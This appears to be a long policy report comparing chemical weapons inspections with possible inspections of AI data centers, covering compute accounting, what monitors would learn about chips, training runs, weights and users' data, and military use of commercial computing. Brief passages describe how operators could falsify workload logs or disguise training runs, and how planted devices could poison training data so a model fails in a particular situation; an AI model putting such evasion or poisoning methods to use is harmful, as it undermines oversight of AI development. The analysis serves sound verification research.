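Inspectors may ask to see control rooms, warehouses, laboratories, waste treatment and the first-aid room. The British checklist includes special air filters, detectors and the medicines that medical staff keep. These are useful clues because workers secretly making nerve agents would need unusual protection. An inspector can also examine a ventilation system without learning how the company makes a commercial product such as weedkiller.

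Then the inspectors go through the records and check the declaration with a mass balance:

opening stock + production + purchases − use − sales − waste and losses = closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 10 tons of the chemical, buys 100, uses 85 and loses 2 as waste should have 23 tons left. If the tanks hold only 15, the inspectors will want to know what happened to the other eight. They can do this check without knowing the reactor's temperature or which catalyst the plant uses. But someone who also knows how much finished product the plant shipped can estimate how efficiently it uses its ingredients, which companies try to hide.

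Companies can protect information that has nothing to do with the treaty. They may cover equipment, log off computers, black out parts of documents, plan a route around sensitive areas, or limit the number of inspectors who enter them. A piece of tape over a gauge is sometimes enough. In the United States, the company has to tell its government escorts which information is confidential, and the escorts will not treat anything else as secret. The UK government advises firms to use these methods sparingly, because a plant that covers everything will look as if it has something to hide.

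Inspections only occasionally involve chemical sampling. Plant staff collect the samples while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors normally analyze them on site. A company can ask the inspectors to test only for chemicals the treaty controls. This restriction matters more than who collects the samples, because a full analysis could reveal other ingredients and products.

The inspectors draft a report within a day of finishing. The company can ask them to correct mistakes or remove sensitive information, and it has a say in how secret the report will be. British officials then make sure the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are not taking any papers without the company's consent. If the company has withheld too many records from the inspectors or kept them out of too many areas, they may report an "uncertainty", which suggests to every member state that the country may be breaking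 the treaty. This seldom happens, and Britain's inspections, about ten a year, mostly pass without incident.

### Who pays if a secret gets out?

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex grew out of a French proposal in 1989 and suggestions from the chemical industry. It requires OPCW to ask for no more information than it needs, to classify and lock up what it receives, and to show it only to staff who need it. As far as possible, staff work with files that don't directly identify the plant. They also sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, according to OPCW (2015).

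These rules formally protect states. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if OPCW's director-general thinks its release could harm that state or the treaty. Greco noticed that the draft did not mention proposals from the companies whose plants were open to inspection. The director-general can punish staff for a leak and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution. But OPCW itself accepts no liability, so a company whose secrets leak cannot recover its losses from it.

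Congress filled that gap in 1998 with the *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation*, which lets a company sue the US government if an international inspector takes its secrets. The company must give a year's notice, during which the government tries to settle the matter through diplomacy. In court, the company must first present plausible evidence that an inspector took or revealed the information, and the government must then disprove it. If the government loses, it must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector and on any foreign firm that knowingly helped. A country that encouraged the leak faces sanctions for at least five years.

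Congress also limited inspections in the United States. Under the U.S. Code, they may not cover pricing, research, personnel or marketing data unless the treaty requires it. An FBI agent accompanies every team, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, presumably so that companies need not fear a fine for something unrelated to weapons.

Two other provisions of U.S. law weaken the treaty. No sample may leave the country for analysis, so if inspectors suspected the United States of cheating, a laboratory on American soil would have to examine the evidence. Under the U.S. Code, the president may also refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The treaty gives governments no such right. A rule meant to protect trade secrets could in principle do other members little harm, but a government could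 use a right to refuse the whole inspection to hide a violation.

OPCW has a Confidentiality Commission to settle disputes. OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) notes that the organization also reports to its members every year on how it handles confidential information. The best-known breach concerned OPCW's inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, rather than a company. In 2020 OPCW's investigators concluded that two former inspectors had disclosed confidential information about that inquiry. There is no comparably well-known case of an inspector stealing a trade secret. That is encouraging after so many visits, but thefts could have gone unreported, because a company might never find out how a rival had learned its process or might prefer not to tell its investors.

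### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

Under the chemical treaty, a challenge inspection can come with as little as 12 hours' notice and last up to 84 hours, with a larger team working around the clock. Britain and other countries have held practice runs, but the UK government says no state has ever requested a real one.

Governments have little need for challenge inspections at declared plants. The Office of Technology Assessment predicted that governments would not "waste" a challenge on a site that routine inspectors could visit anyway. But this doesn't explain why no government has used challenge inspections at secret sites, where negotiators intended them to be used.

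A government that asks for an inspection takes several risks. It has to explain its suspicion, which may expose its spies or satellites. American law, for example, requires the US government to give the site's owner the accuser's evidence or reasons. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. A guilty host might also move a small store before the team reached it, or use managed access to keep the team away. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection it considers abusive by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, so the accuser must also expect a political fight.

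Governments have usually preferred quieter methods, such as asking the other country for an explanation. In Syria, the OPCW used special teams to check the government's declarations and investigate alleged attacks. It is hard to say how much the unused right to request an inspection deters cheating. A government planning a secret weapons plant must consider that a rival could request one, but after nearly three decades without any, it may not worry much.

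### The biological weapons protocol

From 1995, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001, Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States would not support it. He said the protocol would not catch cheaters, would endanger confidential business information and national security, and could undermine export controls.

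Drug and biotechnology companies had newer secrets than most chemical companies, and a stolen sample could be worth more than a stolen measurement, because a thief can grow a living production strain. The American drug industry's trade group opposed routine visits for this reason.

The US government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called this defensive research into what an enemy might do. Foreign inspectors might have disagreed, and they might also have learned where American defenses were weak.

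Confidentiality concerns alone probably would not have defeated the biological weapons protocol. The draft copied whole phrases from the chemical treaty's Confidentiality Annex, and European governments with large drug industries were willing to continue. A bigger difficulty was that inspections were less likely to produce clear evidence of weapons work than those under the chemical treaty. Germs occur in nature, a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity in days, and its staff can clean the equipment before inspectors arrive. Nerve agent in a pesticide plant is strong evidence of a violation, but a vaccine laboratory may have a pathogen only because it makes a vaccine against it.

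American negotiators made this worse by spending years narrowing the visits to protect the secrets of companies and defense laboratories, which left inspectors less able to find a violation. The US government then cited the inspections' weakness as a reason to reject them. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts roughly this outcome when even the least monitoring that would be useful is more than a host will tolerate, although a new administration skeptical of such treaties also played a part.

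### Chemical plants and the five questions

Outsiders can see a chemical plant and follow some of its trade, but they usually can't tell what it is making. States therefore need inspections, especially at plants that can switch from one product to another.

To check a declaration, an inspector needs to see the equipment, the stocks and several years of records, and may need a few samples. Inspectors rarely need to know the exact process conditions, which companies guard most closely.

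Inspectors can see much more than the controlled chemicals, because a plant often makes both controlled and uncontrolled chemicals with the same reactors and pipes. A company can keep separate records for the controlled ones, but inspectors may ask for all the records to check that nobody has moved a batch from one set to the other.

An inspector can remember a temperature or a customer's name, and a rival with a similar plant could use that information fairly quickly. A customer list may be out of date in a year, while a good catalyst can give a company an advantage for much longer. The rival still has to buy the ingredients, run the plant and sell the product.

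Governments signed a treaty that put companies' trade secrets at risk. The industry accepted this after helping to write the rules, and in the United States, Congress also gave companies a right to compensation. An inspection could cost a company some of its profits, but one visit was unlikely to expose its whole business, and few of its trade secrets would have helped a foreign army.

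## What commercial and research secrets would a data center inspection expose?

A chemical inspector can check a plant's declaration by comparing what went into its tanks with what came out. A monitor at an AI data center could similarly check computation. The chips can perform only so many operations in a month, so an operator that accounts for nearly all of them shows that too few were left for a secret training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

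No treaty has put data center inspection into practice, but engineers know the machines well enough to work out what each measurement would reveal. That could range from the site's address to the finished model.

### Location, power and chips

The address and the power supply of a large AI data center are usually public already. The research group Epoch AI finds these sites through news reports, building permits and satellite images, then estimates what is inside. Its best clue is the cooling equipment, which has to remove nearly all the heat the computers give off. Analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units and their fans, and calculate:

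IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The analysts then estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power that one chip and its share of the server need. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.

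At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI's analysts saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They did worse at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they mistook condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious fans outside.

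Outsiders can also estimate these details for data centers in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion, with as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It also names the two Huawei chip models the site probably uses. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

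Parties to an arms agreement could use a list of sites and their power supplies to identify where a large training run could take place and rule out places that are too small. A host would reveal little by confirming the list. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an inspection creates no trade-off between transparency and security if outsiders already know everything it would reveal. They also expect businesses to be much less concerned than armed forces about others knowing exactly where their chips are.

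Inspectors could count the chips by walking through the building, and Scher and Thiergart suggest they could also install cameras to make sure no chips leave. The count would show how large a training run the site could support. It would also replace a rough outside estimate with an exact number. For a site with 100,000 chips, an outside estimate with the usual error would fall between 71,000 and 140,000.

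The type of chip may be more sensitive than the number, especially in China. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, so an inspector who found restricted chips would have evidence of smuggling, and their serial numbers might lead to the supplier. A Chinese company might refuse to let inspectors count its chips even if it had never trained an illegal model.

### From a chip count to a training run

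Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a company uses them at 40% of their capacity for 90 days. Each day has 86,400 seconds, so the chips perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

A treaty that required states to declare runs above 10²⁶ operations would cover this one. An outsider who knew only that the site had 71,000 to 140,000 chips, and guessed that they ran at 20% to 50% of capacity, would estimate a total of 1.1 to 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The outsider also might not know whether the chips were training a model.

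Utilization records would narrow the range but would not establish what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify a training run if a government was trying to disguise it. Harack and colleagues note that it is very hard to classify workloads reliably from data on how the hardware is running, even when nobody is hiding anything. The monitor would therefore want the operator to explain the other uses of its chips too.

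The lower the threshold and the more chips a company has, the smaller the share of its computing it can keep secret. To show that it could not have hidden a run of 10²⁶ operations, the operator in the example would have to account for about 68% of its computation over the 90 days. But an operator could spread a secret run over a longer period. In a full year the same chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, so the operator would have to account for 92% of them. A company with a million such chips would have to account for more than 99% of its computation over the year.

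### The research schedule

A rival could also guess at a laboratory's plans from the pattern of its training runs. For example, over two months a laboratory might use 10,000 chips for several runs of about three days and roughly 10²⁴ operations each. It might then run one job ten times as large and, a month later, start the 90-day run on all 100,000 chips. A rival could guess that the laboratory had tried several versions of a new method, confirmed that one worked at a larger scale, and was now training its next major model. The rival could also estimate when the model would be ready.

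If the big run stopped on day 50 and resumed ten days later from an earlier point, the rival would learn that something had gone wrong. Daley warns that a series of summary reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, even if each report contained very little. An analyst could combine the reports with job advertisements, publications and equipment shipments. A state that stored them could also reexamine them years later with better AI.

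The size of a training run becomes more informative once the model is on sale. If one company's model performs as well as a competitor's but took a tenth of the computation to train, the competitor learns that a much more efficient method exists and is worth looking for, even though it does not learn what the method is.

The agreement is meant to reveal some of this information. In Daley's reference case, the United States and China want advance warning of each other's large training runs, so each government is supposed to learn when the other country's big models will be finished. The laboratory would still have good reason to worry that its commercial rivals might learn this too.

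### Network layout and traffic

The network layout shows whether the chips could have worked together on one model. It can also reveal the approximate size of a model that the company serves to customers, because each copy has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. For example, if each copy runs on a group of 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, it has to fit in 1,280 gigabytes, so the model can have at most about 1.3 trillion weights at one byte per weight.

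The traffic between the chips reveals more than the layout does. In a large training run, chips sit idle whenever they wait for results from one another, so companies put a lot of effort into dividing the work well. Someone who could see the size and timing of the messages could infer much of how the work is divided without reading them.

Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared workload. In some common training arrangements, the chips regularly send one another pieces of the model's weights. Unlike a device that only counted bytes, a tap that recorded everything could therefore collect the model itself.

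### Workload records, code, data and weights

An operator could give monitors a log of every large job, with the chips used, the start and end times, and who ordered the job. More detailed records could identify the code and data that produced each model. These would let a monitor connect several smaller jobs that were parts of one long training run. They would also show which ideas the laboratory had tried and which it had abandoned.

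The operator could falsify the log, so the monitor would want to test it. One method is to repeat part of the training:

1. During the run, the company saves copies of the weights at regular intervals.
2. The monitor picks two consecutive copies.
3. Starting from the earlier copy, the monitor runs the declared code on the declared data.
4. If the result closely matches the later copy, the company has probably described that part of the run truthfully.

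This is strong evidence, but the monitor's computer needs the code, a sample of the training data and a nearly complete model. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data center that both sides trust not to leak these secrets, which they admit would be difficult.

The treaty in the reference case limits undeclared computation and does not concern how a model works. A monitor would want code and weights only because the operator could falsify simpler records. How much an inspection would expose therefore depends heavily on how much risk of forgery the two governments will accept.

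### Demand, costs and customers

Companies already try to measure their rivals' computing. OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a firm, SemiAnalysis, that sells this kind of information to businesses.

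Outsiders can estimate an AI company's computing capacity from disclosed and reported figures, but those figures sometimes conflict. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the roughly 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed using at the end of 2025 to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, which is hard to reconcile with having three-quarters as much capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have grown late in the year or used cheaper chips, or that the two figures measure different things. An inspector with access to the sites' records could determine which explanation is right.

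Records from inside would also show how demand changes from hour to hour. Suppose a 100,000-chip site uses 30,000 chips to answer users at four in the morning and 80,000 at eight in the evening. A competitor with these records would learn that the company has 20,000 chips to spare at its busiest time, and could see that number shrink as the business grew. If the company is publicly traded, an inspector could profit from knowing this before investors did.

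Data center costs are partly public. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 H100 chips, which need about 145 megawatts, would cost about $5.5 billion. But the estimate uses the same average for every company, so it does not show what chip discount a particular company negotiated or what it pays for electricity, which a competitor would like to know before setting its own prices.

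AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon and Oracle, and Epoch AI says the arrangements for individual sites are often secret. Inspectors who read the job logs would also learn the tenants' names, how much computing each used, and perhaps which were about to leave. Some of these tenants might not be training AI on a scale that concerns a treaty.

### Users' private data

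A chemical plant's records contain its customers' names, while an AI company's computers may hold the medical questions, unpublished contracts and software that customers have typed into a model. Some companies may keep this material for later training.

A developer could hide a training run by declaring that its chips were answering users. To test this claim, a monitor might ask for a sample of the requests and answers and check that the declared model had produced them. Even a treaty that covers only training could therefore make users' private conversations evidence in an arms inspection.

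A person whose medical history leaks cannot make it secret again, whereas a company can replace a leaked price list, and most data about demand is out of date within months. The people whose data could leak also have no say in the inspection, and some may live in countries that have not signed the agreement. Privacy laws could give a company a legal reason to refuse an inspection, even if it was willing to share its own secrets.

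### Training methods and unreleased models

An inspector could learn something about a model's design without seeing its code. AI researchers often estimate the computation needed to train a language model with this rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data

For a training run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) must be about 5.2 × 10²⁵. The model could have one trillion weights and 52 trillion training tokens, for example, or two trillion weights and 26 trillion tokens. A rival that also knew from the groups of 16 chips that the model had at most 1.3 trillion weights could conclude that the company had trained it on at least 40 trillion tokens.

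The calculation is rough because a company might store each weight in less than a byte or serve a smaller model than the one it trained. But it resembles the chemical industry's study, in which an engineer could reconstruct a secret process by combining individually harmless reports. Even if a treaty protects each measurement separately, combining the measurements could still reveal the model's design.

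The calculation leaves out most of what a competitor would want. It doesn't show which data the company chose, how it cleaned and ordered that data for training, or how it trained the model afterward to reason and follow instructions. These methods are in the code, the research notes and the staff's memories. Some can be explained in a sentence, and a rival with enough chips could try them the same week it learned of them.

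Inspectors might also learn from job logs that the company had a model it had not announced, and roughly how large it was. With access to the weights, they could run the model and find out what it could do. This would be the most useful discovery at the site for a government worried about surprise, but the company could lose its lead before it had sold anything.

### Why stolen weights are a different kind of loss

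A thief could copy a trillion-weight model, which takes up two terabytes, in about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. The company would still have its own copy, so it may not notice the theft.

The file may have been very expensive to produce. The example run uses 216 million chip-hours, which would cost about $420 million at the rate of about $1.95 an hour that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024 for the equivalent of one H100. This excludes staff, data and failed experiments. A thief would pay for none of it and would need only a small group of chips to run one copy of the model.

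Someone who steals an AI model has a finished product, whereas someone who learned a missile's dimensions or a chemical plant's reaction temperature still had to build the missile or run the plant. The thief can use the model, train it further, remove its safeguards or give it to others, and nobody can recover all the copies.

Stolen weights are of limited use. Serving millions of users still takes a great many chips, which Chinese companies find harder to get. The weights don't include instructions for training the next model, though a thief can study them for clues. They also lose commercial value when a better model comes out, perhaps within a year, whereas the design of a nuclear warhead can stay sensitive for decades.

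It is also unclear how much inspections would add to the risk. Foreign intelligence services can already try to break into AI companies or recruit their employees. An inspector who only counts chips has little chance of copying a model. The risk rises sharply if monitors can connect a device to the internal network and leave it there for months. Scher and Thiergart list protecting model weights from theft among the preparations that must begin early, since any new equipment poses a greater risk to a company with poor security.

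### Sabotage and planted devices

A host might try to prevent theft of information by allowing monitoring equipment into the building but never letting the equipment's data out. That would not protect the host against sabotage, because a device that sends nothing out can still damage what is inside.

The simplest danger is that inspectors learn which transformers, cables and pumps the site most needs. Satellite images show the substation, but a visitor might see which parts have no backup. An enemy could use this knowledge in an attack years later, unless the operator had rebuilt that part of the site.

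A visitor could also plant a device, or the monitoring equipment could contain a hidden function. Either might record passwords, interrupt a training run at a bad moment, or cause small errors that engineers would blame on faulty chips. Someone able to alter the training data could add examples that taught the model to fail in a particular situation. No inspections have taken place, so there are no recorded cases of this happening during one. Harack and colleagues give a related example, in which a state supplies chips it has secretly modified to work against the buyer.

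Some proposed monitoring equipment is designed to be able to stop the host's computers. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive confirmation that their owner is complying. If a rival government issued the confirmations, it could withhold them during a crisis. Baker and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

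Soviet officials could examine inspectors' neutron detectors before missile inspections. These were simple instruments that the inspectors carried in and out. A network tap, by contrast, contains chips and software, stays connected to valuable equipment, and may need updates. A host could inspect a tap much more thoroughly than the Soviets inspected the detectors and still miss something.

### The dispute over distillation

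A 2026 dispute shows how much the United States government values even an indirect copy of a model's abilities. A developer can make such a copy through distillation, by asking a strong model many questions and training its own model on the answers, without seeing the strong model's weights.

In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests since late 2024, many of them sent through resellers that helped the companies get around regional restrictions. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They argue that distillation saved the companies a lot of time and money, and that DeepSeek's published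 training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took.

The agencies also call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, which they infer from its scale and sophistication. This is weak evidence, because a company can make millions of requests and still make most of its progress through its own work. Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the first version of R1 came out at the start of that year.

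AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, leaves little doubt that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is common. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. Reuters found that distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. An American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said better engineering, algorithms and data had also contributed.

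China rejects the accusation. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

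American AI companies sell answers from their models to the public. If Washington treats the bulk collection of these answers as a threat to its technological lead, it is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors near the weights, which would give them the whole model. Beijing may be just as wary of American inspectors, since it already suspects that the United States uses complaints about security to hold Chinese companies back.

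The two governments were also in dispute over chip restrictions and trade, and both had reasons to exaggerate. The episode is therefore better evidence of their distrust than of what the secrets are worth. It also shows that rivals can obtain part of a model's ability without entering a data center. If distillation is as effective as the American official believes, inspections would add less to what China can already get, though neither government is likely to find this reassuring.

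### The five questions at a data center

Outsiders can see a large AI data center, estimate its power supply and often guess which chips it uses. They can't see what the chips are doing, and they may not know which company is using them. A state could therefore check from outside whether a site was big enough to matter, but it would need help from inside to check whether a training run had crossed a threshold.

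To rule out a hidden training run, inspectors need a count of the chips and enough records to show how the operator used them over time. They do not need to know how the model works or what it can do, but they might need temporary access to code, data and weights if they can't trust those records.

The same chips may serve many customers, several research projects and military work, so a record that accounts for nearly all of their computation describes nearly all of the company's business. Inspectors checking a controlled chemical at a chemical plant may come across other products, but a data center operator might have to explain its other work to show that it wasn't breaking the rules.

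The secrets stay sensitive for different lengths of time. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data center by computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, so capacity figures soon go out of date. Training methods stay secret until competitors discover them or employees take them to another company. Weights are as easy to copy as any other file and stay valuable until better models replace them. Users' private data may stay sensitive for the rest of their lives.

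A company that admits inspectors to a data center may be risking secrets that belong to others. The chips may belong to a cloud company, the model to an AI company and the conversations to the AI company's users. Chemical companies mostly risked their own trade secrets, and they had years to help write the inspection rules.

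## What would inspectors learn about military work on commercial computers?

A commercial data center's customers may include the host state's armed forces. An inspection could then expose military secrets as well as commercial ones, and the government might refuse it even if the company did not object. Because no such inspection has taken place, the evidence comes from contracts, procurement notices and recent attacks on data centers.

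### American military work on commercial systems

American intelligence agencies were renting commercial computers long before today's AI models existed. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a cloud contract reportedly worth $600 million. The next year Amazon opened a group of linked data centers for top secret data, and in 2017 it opened another for secret data. These data centers have no connection to the public internet, and only people with security clearances may run them. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for cloud orders worth up to $9 billion through 2028, covering both classified and unclassified work.

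The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies are newer. In July 2025 it awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each to help it use AI in national security missions, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to *美国防部与7家AI公司达成协议* (2026) on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网). In August 2026, two more commercial models joined the Pentagon's internal AI service, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

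The Pentagon also uses these models for secret work, sometimes in special versions. In September 2026, officials expected to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic's models by October and had begun to deploy leading models tuned for military use (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The news site The Intercept sued for the contract records, and Biddle (2026) describes them as evidence of an intimate relationship between the military and four AI companies in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. One set of records shows that the military wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

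The awards are only a rough guide to how many chips this work needs, because they also pay for staff and software, and the military has other contracts. A company that spent a whole $200 million award on computing, at the earlier rate of $1.95 an hour, could rent about 11,700 H100 chips for a year. That is less than 1% of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Amazon's plans suggest much faster growth. In November 2025 it announced it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its top secret, secret and other government regions.

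The Pentagon does not publish how many AI chips it uses, how many of them are in buildings with commercial customers, or what most of the classified work is for.

### Chinese military buyers

China has an explicit policy, called military-civil fusion, of sharing technology between the civilian sector and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has led a commission on it since 2017. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organizations to assist state intelligence work.

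Procurement notices show some of what the Chinese military buys. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used them to estimate that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. In a 2025 study, the center examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense groups and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but the military also bought from civilian universities and younger companies without a long history of defense work.

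A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that procurement records for the Chinese military and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. A mention could mean that a buyer wanted to use one of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It does not show that DeepSeek did the work or hosted it in its data centers. Procurement records are better evidence of what the military wants than of where its software runs, and the most secret purchases probably never appear in them. The share of China's commercial AI computing that serves the military is therefore even less certain than the American share.

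### What an inspector could learn at three kinds of site

Military work could run in an ordinary commercial data center, in a separate government section of one, or on a military base. The same inspection would expose different things at each:

| | Shared commercial data center | Separate government section | Data center on a military base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there military work? | Not clear unless the records identify customers | Yes, because it has its own locked rooms and cleared staff | Probably, though a company may only be renting the land |
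| How much? | Only if the records separate it from other work | Roughly, from its power use | Roughly, from its power supply and cooling |
| Does it increase in a crisis? | Hard to see among other customers' jobs | Visible in frequent power readings | Visible in frequent power readings, alongside activity on the base |
| What is it for? | Only with access to requests, code, data or weights | The same | The same, though the work of the base is a clue |

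In the shared building, the military can hide among other customers only if its share is small. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 chips, the operator had to account for 92% of a year's computation. A military customer using 5,000 chips would fit within the unexplained 8%. If it used 20,000, the operator would have to tell the inspectors something about the work or fail the check.

Putting secret work in a separate section lets the host keep inspectors away from it, but makes its power use easier to measure. Suppose a building uses 150 megawatts and inspectors can confirm that the commercial halls use 120. Leaving aside cooling, the closed section must use about 30 megawatts, enough for some 20,000 H100 chips. If the section's power use doubled over three days, the inspectors would not know why, but a rival that was also watching troop movements might conclude that an attack was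 coming. The host could hide such changes by running meaningless jobs to keep the chips equally busy in quiet times, but it would have to pay for the electricity.

The content of the work is the best protected, because an inspector cannot infer it from power readings or a chip count. It becomes vulnerable if the inspector can examine or test a model. Harack and colleagues describe an inspector testing whether the host's model can recognize a particular camouflage pattern. If the model fails, the inspector has learned how to hide equipment from it. An inspector who could compare a military model with the commercial version might also work out which abilities the armed forces had asked for.

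### Why a missile base was simpler

The objects inspected at a missile base had only a military purpose, so confirming that the base was military revealed no secret. The host country knew in advance roughly what inspectors would learn: how many missiles it had and how many warheads they carried. It could also keep unrelated secrets at other sites.

Armed forces might use the same data center chips to plan deliveries of spare parts in the morning and search satellite images for ships in the afternoon, so a chip count reveals less about military strength than a missile count. An inspector who found 20,000 chips in a government section would not know whether they made the armed forces much more dangerous or were mostly used to write reports. But an inspector with access to the work itself could learn about many branches of the armed forces at once, while one who looked into a missile canister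 learned about a single missile.

Under the agreement in Daley's reference case, inspectors would not have to decide whether a job was military. They might still find out, because the host may have to explain the job to show it was not an illegal run.

### How fast can a state turn civilian chips to military use?

An inspector at an entirely commercial site could still learn something of military value. Daley warns that monitors could discover how quickly a state can mobilize its computing, where the bottlenecks are, and, from patterns of outages, how reliable its computers are.

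Both governments have legal means to take over civilian capacity. The United States can use the Defense Production Act to make companies fill its orders first, and China's 2010 mobilization law lets the government requisition civilian resources. The practical work would probably go in this order:

1. The company frees chips by pausing training runs or limiting service to its customers.
2. Engineers separate those chips from the company's other networks and control who can reach them. For secret work, they also need cleared staff and a secure building.
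3. The military moves its models and data onto the chips and connects them to the people who need the results.

The first step could take hours, but the second might take months if the building had never handled secrets. A count of civilian chips would therefore greatly overstate what a government could use for classified work in the first week of a war. Inspectors could make a much better estimate if they saw which commercial halls already had separate networks and guarded rooms.

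Inspectors could also see how much capacity was free. In the earlier example, a company with 100,000 chips needed 80,000 of them for its customers at the busiest hour. The government could take the other 20,000 without anyone noticing, but would have to cut off paying customers to get more. A state with little to spare might want to hide this, as Britain hid its low stocks of war material between the wars, while a state with plenty might be glad for a rival to know.

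The value of this secret is hard to estimate. More computing could help an army analyze images or find weaknesses in an enemy's software, but there is no accepted way to measure how much military strength 20,000 chips would add. Governments planning for the worst may assume the secret is very valuable.

### Data centers as targets

Armed forces have already attacked data centers. Microsoft reported in 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a Ukrainian government data center. Shortly before the invasion, Ukraine had changed its law to allow government data in commercial clouds, and it then moved much of the data abroad.

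In March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran sent drones against American data centers in the Gulf (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). The drones damaged Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which were still mostly offline six months later. Iran attacked the Bahrain site again in July, and its Revolutionary Guards called the target Amazon's central data infrastructure in the country (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Iran claimed to have destroyed the site in retaliation for alleged American strikes on an unfinished nuclear plant (Morales, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, 2026). Amazon had moved its operations elsewhere in April, so the July attack probably had little effect on customers.

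It is unclear whether these sites did any military work. Iran may have chosen them because they were valuable, American and within reach. A government therefore can't assume that having civilian customers will keep a data center safe in a war.

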